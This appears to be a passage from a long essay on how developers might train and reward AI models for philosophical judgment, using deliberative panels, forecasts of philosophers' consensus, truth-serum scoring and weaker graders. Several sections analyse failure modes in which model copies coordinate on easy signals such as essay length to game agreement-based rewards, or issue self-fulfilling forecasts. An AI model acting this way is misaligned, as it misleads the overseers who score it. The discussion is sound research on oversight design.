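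The choice of questions matters when training a model to predict the judgments people reach after deliberation. Christiano points out that a predictor could be right about 99.999% of randomly generated questions and still be useless, since nearly all such questions are gibberish and it might fail on every one that makes sense. He proposes training it on the kinds of questions it will have to answer. Likewise, an audit based on trolley problems would provide little evidence about a model that people mostly consult about copying digital minds.

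The audit can't include questions that people are unable to understand. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligent system deciding whether a complex interaction involving a million bots counts as manipulation, when it can't explain the case to a human. No panel could deliberate on this. The predictor would still extrapolate a guess from easier cases, but nobody could check it. Suppose people can understand four questions in five, and the predictor is right on 95% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but its accuracy in the audit will be 95%.

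Even with the oracle's help, people may be unable to answer such questions. Christiano writes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hopes that adults have passed some threshold, because they know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the answer. This seems right for chess, since an adult who followed his procedure would probably play perfectly. It is much less clear that ethics has such a threshold. Christiano accepts that if it doesn't, the child's failure suggests that adults will fail too, but he still expects adults' considered judgment to be much wiser than they are.

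### What deliberation does to opinions

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating, so the organisers can tell whether deliberation, rather than events in the news, changed opinions. The comparison doesn't show whether the opinions improved. Research on citizens' assemblies, which work in a similar way, has had mixed results. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), assemblies can bring opinions closer together or drive them apart, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

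Their own experiments, with 5,734 people in Britain, used an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate in ideal conditions will reach agreement. Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another directly:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
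2. One model drafted several statements for the whole group. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and a program used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members ranked the leading drafts and privately criticised the winner.
4. The system wrote new versions in light of the criticism, and the members ranked those.

In 75 groups that also had a human mediator, members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators could earn a bonus for writing popular statements, but they were not professionals.

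The changes in people's own opinions are more important for choosing a training target. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by the gap between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. Each person who joins the larger side adds 40 points, so this is about one extra person joining the larger side for every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. But people said their view hadn't changed after 60% of the discussions.

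The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly for 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Opinion shifted on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
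| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the others, and Tessler and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Views on Brexit didn't change. On asylum and national pride, a minority view became the majority view, so the assembly wasn't simply moving towards its initial majority view.

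### Learning or going along

People may come to agree because they learned from one another or merely because they gave in. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers said which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about a third of the time, and much less often when they could answer in private. Users of the Habermas Machine wrote and voted in private, which should have reduced the pressure to conform.

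A comparison group of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement, and their agreement didn't change. They could see roughly how many people were on each side and read everyone's reasons, which counts against simple conformity or simple learning as the explanation for convergence in the other groups. The group statement apparently made the difference. Tessler and colleagues conclude that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift their perspective. A less favorable explanation is that they had trained the system to write text people would endorse, and such text is persuasive. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged similarly, so the effect doesn't seem peculiar to AI.

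The researchers also checked whether people drifted towards the majority because the statements favoured it. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't reliably move further in that direction, and the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their numbers justified. Even so, the larger side grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20 to 26%. Better arguments on the more popular side or some remaining pressure to conform could explain this.

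A developer could separate the effect of arguments from the effect of knowing how many people agree more directly by giving some panels only the arguments and others only the numbers. Only changes in the first kind of panel could come from the arguments. Instructions may also help, such as LMCA's rule that raters shouldn't change a score merely because others disagreed.

### When endorsement is the standard

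So far, the panel's verdict has stood in for the right answer. Carlsmith gives a reason to think that, for some questions, what people would endorse on reflection is the right answer. He calls his goal "human-like" philosophy, instead of good or correct philosophy, because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to a new case. People may still care a great deal about how the concept is extended, even if they can't describe their own method.

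An AI might be able to foresee which of several true sentences will leave a listener with a false belief. People accept some tact and condemn some misleading truths, and many rules fit that practice equally well but differ in what they would allow this AI to say. If nothing beyond human practice favours one of the rules, the right one is whichever people would endorse after thinking it through. Carlsmith suspects the same is true outside ethics, for example when science changes and people have to decide whether an old concept still applies.

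An AI's concepts may not need to match people's exactly. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", could still be honest in all the cases that matter. But the match has to be closer in unusual cases, where people most need to rely on the AI's philosophy.

Even if Carlsmith is right, a panel's verdict is still a proxy for the standard, which is what people would endorse after full reflection. A developer has only what some of them said after a few hours or days. An anti-realist can therefore agree with a realist that a particular panel got something wrong.

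Realists object that even full reflection can go wrong. Aristotle thought about slavery more carefully than most people of his time, and he defended it. One reply is that his conditions weren't ideal, since he never had to argue the matter with slaves as equals. This is fair if the theory already required such conditions. But if we know that someone's reflection was inadequate only because it led to the wrong conclusion, we are judging the reflection by the answer, when the theory was meant to judge answers by the reflection that produced them.

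Realists and anti-realists would also respond differently when a model rejects a panel's verdict. For a realist, the model may have discovered a truth the panel missed, and rewarding agreement would train it not to report such discoveries. An anti-realist could agree only if people would accept the model's view after further reflection. Either might want to show the model's argument to a new panel, but that panel's verdict could then depend on how the model presents the argument.

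### The order of the arguments

Suppose a person's support for a legal market in kidneys starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. When she hears an argument for a position within 40 points of her current view, she moves halfway towards that position. She dismisses arguments for positions further away. One argument supports a position at 20 and another supports one at 85.

If she hears the first argument first, she moves to 35, and the second is then too far away to affect her. If she hears the second one first, she moves to 67.5 and dismisses the first. The order of the same two arguments therefore determines which side of the scale she ends up on. Repeating them widens the gap between the two outcomes, since each time she moves closer to the argument she already accepts. Real people are less mechanical, but many read an argument more charitably when it is close to what they already believe.

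David Sobel and Connie Rosati have raised similar problems for ideal-adviser theories. To advise you on whether to become a monk or a soldier, your adviser would have to know what it is like to live each life. But experiencing one first may change how the other seems, and no order is obviously correct.

A developer can at least measure this by giving several panels the same arguments in different orders. If the panels all reach the same verdict, that verdict is a safer target. If they don't, the developer could reward the model for predicting how they split instead of for giving either verdict. The British assembly is slightly encouraging because separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five questions, although they all used the same mediator.

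Panels may also disagree because of who is on them. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with the question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and he doesn't try to answer either. A random sample of citizens represents the public, but its members may miss a flaw that a philosopher would notice, and philosophers have shared assumptions too. Averaging can hide disagreement between groups. If 90% of panels in one country approve of kidney markets and 10% do in another, a pooled target of 50% describes neither country. A predictor that gave a separate figure for each country would be more informative, although someone would still have to choose which country's judgments to reward.

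### When AI supplies the arguments

AI could make deliberation much cheaper by writing the briefings, answering questions and summarising the discussion. But the model would then help produce the judgments it is supposed to match. Suppose its briefings move every panel five points towards one side. The predictor learns the shifted verdicts, the next model learns from the predictor, and that model writes the next briefings. New panels that read these briefings will confirm the predictions, so the audit won't detect the shift.

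Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of bias. The share of the Habermas Machine's statements that leaned towards a position didn't reliably predict whether people moved towards it. This is reassuring about balance, but the test couldn't detect a statement that leaned towards neither side but left out the best argument for one. The system also doesn't check facts, so if the participants are misinformed, its statements may be wrong too.

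Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each session. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect faded within months, so a developer might use only verdicts that a panel still holds after a similar delay.

The developer could also hold some deliberations without AI-written material and compare the verdicts. A large difference would be a warning, but it wouldn't show which panel to believe. The AI might have misled its panel, or it might have raised a consideration that the other panel missed.

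## Can an AI be rewarded for predicting future philosophical consensus?

The panels in the previous chapter deliberated for hours or days, but philosophers can spend decades on a question. A developer could ask a model to forecast what philosophers will believe at the end of that time. Nobody can look up whether it is wrong to eat meat, but a survey in 2040 could show how many ethicists think it is, and a program could score the forecast against that result.

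Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that by 2040 most specialists in applied ethics will say that eating meat is ordinarily wrong. This is plausible, since in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers in all fields, 48% said eating meat was permissible and about 45% said it wasn't. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The model scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the majority appears and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

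The majority could come about in several ways:

- Someone refutes the best remaining defence of eating meat, and its supporters change their minds.
- Departments hire more people who work on animal ethics, while older colleagues retire with their views unchanged.
- Cheap cultivated meat makes vegetarianism normal among academics, and few of them want to defend the alternative.

The model scores 0.09 in every case. Training will mostly teach the model to predict hiring and fashion if those are easier to predict than good arguments.

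### How much do philosophers change their minds?

Bourget and Chalmers asked the same 30 questions in 2009 and 2020, at about 100 comparable departments each time. A view's swing is the change in its support minus the average change across all the options. If one of two views rises from 50% to 54% while the other stays at 30%, the first has a swing of +2. The table shows four of the largest changes. Contextualists think the truth of a claim to know something depends partly on the speaker's situation, such as how much is at stake, and invariantists deny this.

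| View | Swing at comparable departments | Swing among people who answered both surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantism about knowledge claims | −7.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-classical logic | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| Contextualism about knowledge claims | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| Don't divert the trolley | +3.1 | +5.9 |

The ten largest swings that Bourget and Chalmers list for the comparable departments range from 3.1 to 7.5 points over eleven years and involve nine of the 30 questions. With 30 questions, chance alone could easily produce a few swings of three or four points. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points.

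Hiring does seem to affect which views gain support. Between the surveys, the departments moved towards the view that some knowledge is a priori, meaning independent of experience, but the people who answered both surveys moved away from it. Bourget and Chalmers found that views which did better in the departments than among these repeat respondents were often more popular with younger philosophers. A developer could remove much of the effect of hiring by scoring forecasts about a fixed group of people. This wouldn't remove the effect of fashion, and it would leave even less change to predict.

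When opinions move slowly, a forecaster can do well without knowing any philosophy. Suppose the leading view changes on three questions out of 30. A program that gives every leading view a 90% chance of staying ahead will average 0.09, the same score as the model in the meat example. A developer would have to reward a model for beating this program, and 30 questions provide little evidence of whether it has. A model that guessed at random which way opinion would move on each question would get 20 or more right about 5% of the time.

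### Does philosophy converge on anything?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) argues that philosophers have converged much less on the big questions of their field than scientists have on those of the hard sciences. In the 2009 survey, the leading view had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions. He also notes that mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved another seven, while none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has led to universal agreement. Chalmers's optimistic guess is that the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 might have risen by 10 to 20 percentage points by 2009, which is at most about one point per decade.

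He thinks this is partly because an argument for a surprising conclusion usually has at least one premise that opponents can easily reject. They do so, take on some extra commitments, and end up with a more sophisticated version of the view they started with.

Some philosophers think progress consists in discarding views. Chalmers agrees that philosophers discard views, but says these are mostly small or simple versions of a theory. One of his examples is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which he says philosophers have converged on rejecting. Yet about a fifth of respondents to the question in the 2020 survey accepted that definition or leaned towards it. Some of them may have meant it only as a rough account, but a forecaster who had predicted that the view would disappear would still have lost points.

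Another claim is that philosophers make progress by founding sciences. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew out of philosophy, so the questions that remain are the ones nobody has found a way to settle. Chalmers accepts part of this but points out that the new sciences often left the original questions open. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. Questions that move to another field complicate forecasting because philosophers may stop asking them. The philosopher George Berkeley wrote about how people see distance, but anyone scoring a forecast on that subject today would have to ask psychologists.

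Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. He argues that philosophers have solved many of their predecessors' problems but use the same names for new ones. If he is right, a forecasting test needs to specify the exact question in advance. Otherwise, a model might correctly predict that philosophers will reject a particular version of dualism and lose points because the survey only asks about "dualism".

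The size of the group whose consensus the AI predicts also matters. The LSE's abstract for *Are Philosophers Absurd?* suggests looking for progress in small research communities instead of the whole profession. Such communities may change their minds more often about narrow claims, which would give a developer more forecasts to score. But their members are more likely to share teachers and assumptions.

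### Backtesting on the past

Waiting until 2040 would make training very slow. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposes testing forecasting methods on a model trained only on text up to 2019, by asking it about events up to 2024. A similar test in philosophy could work as follows:

1. Train a model on text written before 1963, the year Gettier published his counterexamples.
2. Ask how likely it is that most specialists in the theory of knowledge will reject the justified true belief definition by 1975.
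3. Ask about other views too, including many that didn't lose support. Otherwise the model could score well by always predicting change.
4. Score the answers against later journals and textbooks.

A model that gave a high probability because it had thought of a case like Smith's coins would have shown insight. A model that gave the same probability because most definitions eventually fail would get the same score, so the developer would need to read the models' reasons to tell them apart.

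*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment in learning from much longer periods. It used a model to represent people from each century from the 13th to the 21st, and summarised each model's moral outlook as 19 numbers. In a task called PG-Predict, an AI learned from the preferences of each century's model in turn, and scored higher the closer its own values came to those of later centuries.

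Qiu and colleagues compared AIs that just followed the current century with AIs that extrapolated from earlier ones. When training used a reward model, the best extrapolating method scored 29.5 and the best following method 23.3. With direct training on preference pairs, following scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. They call these results exploratory and say their stand-ins were limited in how well they could reflect historical trends in values.

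The stand-ins were also versions of Llama 3, a model from 2024, with extra training on old texts, so the 13th-century version had already learned from modern writing. The task also counts any move towards later values as progress. On a similar test, an AI in 1880 would have scored well by predicting that eugenics would be popular in the 1920s.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a modern model trained on a few hundred old passages could imitate a period's style fairly well, but that this training was unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism. More recent projects train models from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. The descriptions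 were more surprising for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the measure levelled off.

Some later knowledge still got in. An earlier version knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the larger one knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that such leaks can come from misdated modern documents, or from old books with newer introductions and footnotes. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers when teaching it to converse. They say this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period, and one version wrote in listicles after this training.

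Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter about keeping out later text. They removed library stamps and other modern additions from the books in their training data. When they taught the model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers built from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They still say that removing every leak from scanned historical text is difficult.

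Leaks could be especially hard to find in philosophy. If a scanned copy of Mill has an introduction from 1950, the model may learn which objections to utilitarianism later philosophers took seriously, without learning any dates. Even a correctly dated collection may contain hints about the future, because libraries are more likely to have kept and scanned the books that later readers valued.

Old text is also scarce, which limits what these models can do. On a set of difficult school science questions, the 1913 model got 28% right and the 1930 model 36%, compared with 52% for a much smaller modern one. So if the 1930 model failed to anticipate Gettier, we would learn little about whether a better reasoner could have.

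A more recent cutoff would help with both problems. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the ChronoGPT family of models has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by that year. A researcher could ask the 2009 version to forecast the swings in the 2020 survey. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on philosophical opinion.

### Paying for answers that never resolve

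Economists have designed ways to pay people for honest answers when nobody will ever learn the truth. Suppose Anna finds a flaw in an essay on free will. Readers find a flaw in 20% of such essays, but because she found one in this essay, she thinks 40% of other readers would too. Suppose also that a developer pays her only if she agrees with another reader. She then has a better chance of being paid if she hides the flaw and says the essay is fine, because she expects 60% of readers to say so.

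**Peer prediction** treats Anna's report as a forecast of another reader's report. The developer turns "flawed" into a forecast of 40% that the other reader will say "flawed", and "fine" into a forecast of 15%. (These figures fit together, since 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%.) The developer then gives her a Brier score based on what the other reader says. Anna expects

- "flawed" to score 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24
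- "fine" to score 0.4 × 0.85² + 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.30

so she does better by telling the truth. This method assumes that the developer knows how one reader's opinion bears on another's, and that the other reader is honest.

**The Bayesian truth serum**, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know these figures. Every reader gives an opinion and also predicts how many others will share it. The score for an opinion is

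ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

so people earn more for opinions that turn out to be surprisingly common. Suppose 40% of readers say the essay is flawed. They predict 40%, like Anna, while everyone else predicts 15%. The average prediction is about 22% (the method uses a geometric average), so "flawed" earns ln(0.40/0.22), or about +0.6, while the majority's answer earns about −0.2. A further payment rewards accurate predictions. The method assumes a large group of readers who start with the same expectations and update them correctly, each treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's.

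Philosophers may not meet these conditions. PhilPapers also asked people to predict the results of its 2009 survey, and 727 took part. Bourget and Chalmers concluded that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about what their colleagues think. If most philosophers underestimate how many of their colleagues believe in God, that belief will be surprisingly common, but this isn't evidence that God exists.

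In a **self-resolving market**, readers take turns estimating the chance that the essay is flawed, and each sees the previous estimates. The market may close at random after each estimate. When it closes, the last few readers get a fixed fee, and earlier readers earn more the closer they came to the final estimate. If the first reader says 40% and the market closes at 70%, the program scores her as if 70% were the best available answer. This scoring method assumes that later readers know more than earlier ones and report honestly, but the fixed fee gives the last few no financial reason to make an effort.

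All these methods also let readers coordinate on something other than merit. If two copies of a model call every essay over 2,000 words flawed, they can predict each other's verdicts on those essays perfectly. Training copies on these rewards might produce this result even if no copy plans to cheat, because it is easier for them to agree about an essay's length than about its logic. Even when the methods work as intended and reward honest opinions, honest readers may all miss the same flaw.

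### When agreement is evidence

In *What Philosophical Consensus Can Tell Us About Philosophical Progress*, Smith considers a defence of consensus based on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 105 philosophers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority has about an 85% chance of being right. But if each adopts the opinion of one of five teachers, with 21 students per teacher, the majority has only a 59% chance. And if each philosopher has a 45% chance of being right, a larger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

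Influential people can make opinions less independent. In 1951, W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterwards, and Chalmers thinks this was partly due to Quine's position in the profession and his influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65% of philosophers accepted the distinction. A model making forecasts in 1950 might have been rewarded both for predicting that philosophers would reject the distinction by 1970 and for predicting that they would accept it again by 2009.

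People also choose which questions to specialise in. In the 2009 survey, about seven in ten specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 15% of all respondents. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to enter the field. A developer would reward opposite forecasts depending on whether the target was the specialists' view or the whole profession's, and the percentages don't show which group is right.

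An AI's forecasts could influence the opinions it is predicting. Suppose 40% of ethicists will condemn eating meat if a trusted AI forecasts a 0% chance that a majority will, 60% will if it forecasts a 100% chance, and the share rises evenly in between. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would then both cause the outcome they predict and get a perfect Brier score of 0. Training on these scores wouldn't reward the model for favoring the view with better arguments, and forecasts near 50%, which express the most uncertainty, would score worst.

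Qiu and colleagues simulated this kind of influence in a task called PG-Coevolve. They trained the stand-in for each century's people on the AI's outputs, then measured how close the stand-in came to the values of later centuries. This measure would reveal an AI that held people back, but it would also reward one that pushed them towards whatever values later centuries happened to hold.

Developers could keep a model's forecasts secret until they resolve, so that the forecasts don't influence philosophers. But if philosophers use the same model to write and review papers, the model could still promote the view it forecast. Backtests avoid this problem because the model can't influence past opinion, such as what philosophers thought in 1975.

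Consensus can still be evidence when it forms under open criticism. Philosophers can build a reputation by refuting a popular view, so one that survives decades of attempts has passed a difficult test. Suppose a view has a 50% chance of being true, and that true views become the consensus 60% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. A consensus then raises the chance that the view is true to 75%. If fashion or a dominant school causes false views to become the consensus 50% of the time, the chance rises only to about 55%.

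*Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes pessimism about philosophy's progress from pessimism about philosophers' reliability. Someone can accept that philosophers rarely converge and still think the agreements they do reach are informative. This is most plausible for narrow claims that critics had an obvious way to attack, such as a definition that one counterexample would refute. A developer could reward forecasts about claims like these and ask the model to name the argument that will change people's minds. In the meat example, the model would score better if philosophers who changed their view cited the argument it had named than if retirements produced the majority.

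## Can philosophical skill be carried over from subjects with answers or from weaker graders?

A reward for forecasting consensus still scores a model against philosophers' opinions. A developer could instead choose or train a model on subjects that have answers, and hope that its reasoning skill carries over to philosophy. Or they could start from the judgment of today's philosophers and use each generation of models to grade a better one.

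### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

The blogger Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a plan that the essay credits to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems, each with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give intuitions a lot of weight. Another might prefer simple theories to theories that fit every observation, or trust intuitions about principles more than intuitions about cases.
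2. They test the systems on questions with answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. They ask the systems that did best the questions nobody can check.

In the computer model of reflective equilibrium, the agent kept or gave up her judgment about the drowning swimmers depending on the weight given to simplicity, and nothing in the model determined that weight. Shulman's plan would set such weights based on their track record.

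The plan assumes that a good method in physics is also a good method in ethics. Simple theories do well in physics partly because measurements contain random errors. A curve that passes through every data point copies those errors, so it often predicts new points worse than a straight line that misses most of them slightly. A system that had learned to prefer simple theories for this reason might accept total utilitarianism and treat the intuition against the repugnant conclusion as a measurement error. But nobody can find out whether the intuition is an error by repeating it, as a physicist can with a measurement.

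Carlsmith gives the assumption some support. He thinks much of philosophy is probably ordinary clear reasoning, perhaps combined with rules of thumb that have worked in subjects with answers, such as a preference for simplicity. But he also gives a reason to doubt it. Different alien species would plausibly arrive at similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, since it either is safe or isn't, but it is less obvious that they would do ethics in similar ways.

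A more specific objection is that ethics may require the right starting intuitions. Suppose two systems reason by the same rules, but one starts from the intuition that animal pain matters as much as human pain and the other from the intuition that it hardly matters. They could get the same scores in mathematics, physics and forecasting, so the test would keep both or reject both. Bentham's Bulldog suggests consulting a mix of the best systems, but a mix of these two would only produce a view somewhere between theirs.

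The essay replies that whatever makes a system superintelligent may also improve its intuitions. People neglect scale because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't neglect it. This could help with some disputes. In the debate about the repugnant conclusion, Bob dismissed the intuition against world Z because nobody can imagine 2,000 billion lives. If a system that had no trouble with large numbers still found Z worse, Bob would need another reply. It is harder to see how a better grasp of numbers would settle how much animal pain matters.

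Bentham's Bulldog also considers the possibility that no special plan is necessary. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they then used in philosophy, even though it didn't select them for having true beliefs about Newcomb's problem. Superintelligent systems might become good at philosophy in the same way. The essay gives about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer major moral questions correctly.

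### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Current models provide some evidence about transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't improved by a similar amount in other areas. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another was rewarded for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

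| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

The other reasoning tests covered science, medicine, programming and planning. The last column includes following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, and imitation made the model much worse at these. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words far more than the reward did. The reward mostly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so".

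Imitation carried over less than the middle column suggests, because most of that column's gain comes from the planning test, on which the base model scored only 10.7. Without that test, the averages are 36.6 for the base model, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after training with the reward. So the reward did improve reasoning in other subjects, but all of those subjects had answer keys.

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics with a verifier also improved conversation, which has no answer key, but less than half as much as training on chat prompts with a reward model. Some of that improvement may come from learning to hold a conversation at all, which the base model could barely do. With the same reward model, the conversation score varied with the training prompts, from 34.3 for mathematics to 47.8 for questions from many subjects and 61.2 for chat. If philosophy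 is similar, training on mathematics will help somewhat, but a developer will also need philosophical questions and a way to score the answers.

Some methods described as working without verifiers still need reference answers. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a model according to how probable its reasoning makes the reference answer, so it doesn't need a program that can recognise a correct answer in any wording. But if the reference answer to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is "no", the model learns to write reasoning that leads to "no".

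There is less evidence about philosophy itself. Thinking modes, which developers probably train mainly on mathematics and code, had mixed effects on LMCA performance. Dhoot and colleagues tested a different kind of training on two of Google's Gemma models. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, put each in a model's prompt, and trained a copy of the model to answer the same way without the prompt. The smaller model's average loss when rating LMCA's critiques was 0.355 before training and between 0.341 and 0.357 after training on each of 12 descriptions. The larger model's was 0.318 before and between 0.310 and 0.324 after. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

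A developer can therefore change a model's attitude to risk without noticeably damaging its judgment of arguments, at least in these two models. But training on one comparison character, the keeper of a small town's mineral collection, made both models somewhat worse at rating critiques. Training also changed some philosophical attitudes it wasn't meant to change. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B initially agreed with evidential decision theory on 63% of DTBench's attitude questions, and on 48% to 57% after training on the risk-averse descriptions. Training on a risk-seeking character also lowered the figure, to 47%, so risk aversion may not be the cause.

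### Learning from a weaker teacher

If philosophers grade a model that is better at philosophy than they are, the model has to learn more from their grades than the graders know. Researchers studied the general problem in 2023 and 2024 using questions with answers. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. They measured the result by

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

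where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability and did much better than its teacher on standard language tests. It recovered far less of the gap when it had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like grading essays.

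In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. A strong model may already contain much of the knowledge it needs, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to perform.

This explanation suggests that a teacher's consistent errors are more harmful than random ones. If a philosopher mislabels one essay in ten at random, the simplest pattern in the labels is still the quality of the essays. But if she always marks down essays that deny free will, a capable student can learn that rule too. The effects of order and wording on philosophers' judgments are also consistent errors.

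LMCA would allow a test of easy-to-hard transfer in philosophy. A developer could train a model on critiques whose ratings the experts agreed on immediately, then test it on those whose ratings they settled only after hours of discussion.

### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes using weaker graders to train successive generations of AIs. Philosophers grade the first AIs, and developers improve these until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Each time, the graders assess how good the reasoning is and try not to reward agreement with their own conclusions.

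The ladder depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and they often can. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, though few could have written his books. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this ability might run out at some level, but thinks it would be a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly.

The ladder could be limited even if every generation can judge work better than its own. Suppose philosophers can reliably judge work up to 10 points better than their own, the AIs they train can judge work up to 5 points better than theirs, and the margin keeps halving with each generation. The ladder then never reaches 20 points above the philosophers, however many generations it has.

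A bias that all the graders share is a further problem. Suppose merit and confident prose vary independently among a model's answers, each with a variance of 1. The grader's score is the merit plus w times the confidence. In each generation, the developer keeps the best of 100 answers and trains the next model to write at that level. Then

gain in merit = 2.5 / √(1 + w²)

and the gain in confidence is w times as large. The table shows the total gains after five generations.

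| Graders' weight on confidence | Merit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every generation | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 at first, growing by half each time | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 for or against, at random each time | 11.2 | 0 on average |

In the first row, the bias persists because each generation of graders inherits it. It could also grow, as in the second row, if models trained to write confidently learn to expect good philosophy to sound confident. In that case, the graders' scores rise by 6.8 points by the fifth generation, but only 0.9 points come from greater merit. In the last row, the graders' biases are unrelated and tend to cancel out. The calculation assumes that writing more confidently doesn't reduce an essay's merit. If confident essays tend to concede fewer objections, merit would fall once graders gave confidence enough weight.

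A developer could have philosophers check every generation of graders on work the philosophers can still judge, including essays with planted flaws. This would catch a preference for confident prose that grew from one generation to the next, but not a bias the philosophers had from the beginning.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers the objection that an ideal Kantian might be exactly as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian. Graders who reward only skill would then have no reason to prefer either, and different ladders could lead to different theories. Bentham's Bulldog replies that philosophers seem to know some substantive things, such as that logical positivism is false, and that enough skill might reveal which moral theory is true, just as enough skill in biology reveals that evolution is true. Critics could answer that biologists rely on evidence such as fossils and DNA as well as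 skill.

### Carlsmith's programme

Carlsmith combines several of these methods. He would start by collecting the best human examples of philosophical reasoning and training models on them. He especially wants examples of people extending a concept in practice, which academic papers rarely contain. For instance, a teacher writing a reference may have to decide whether leaving out a student's weakness would be dishonest. He would also train related skills, including logic, the careful distinctions lawyers draw, the calibration of good forecasters and poets' sensitivity to language.

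The best human evaluators would then judge reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves. For reasoning too advanced for them to judge, Carlsmith would rely on scalable oversight, meaning methods such as debate that help weaker judges supervise stronger systems. These steps face the problems described above, and he doesn't claim any of them is sufficient.

Two other parts of the programme don't depend on grading finished essays. One is to run experiments on how models generalise. For example, researchers could train a model on everyday cases of honesty, then see what it does when it can predict exactly which true sentences will mislead a listener. The other, Carlsmith suggests, is to let models reflect on their own principles, and perhaps modify themselves in a contained setting, to see where they end up.

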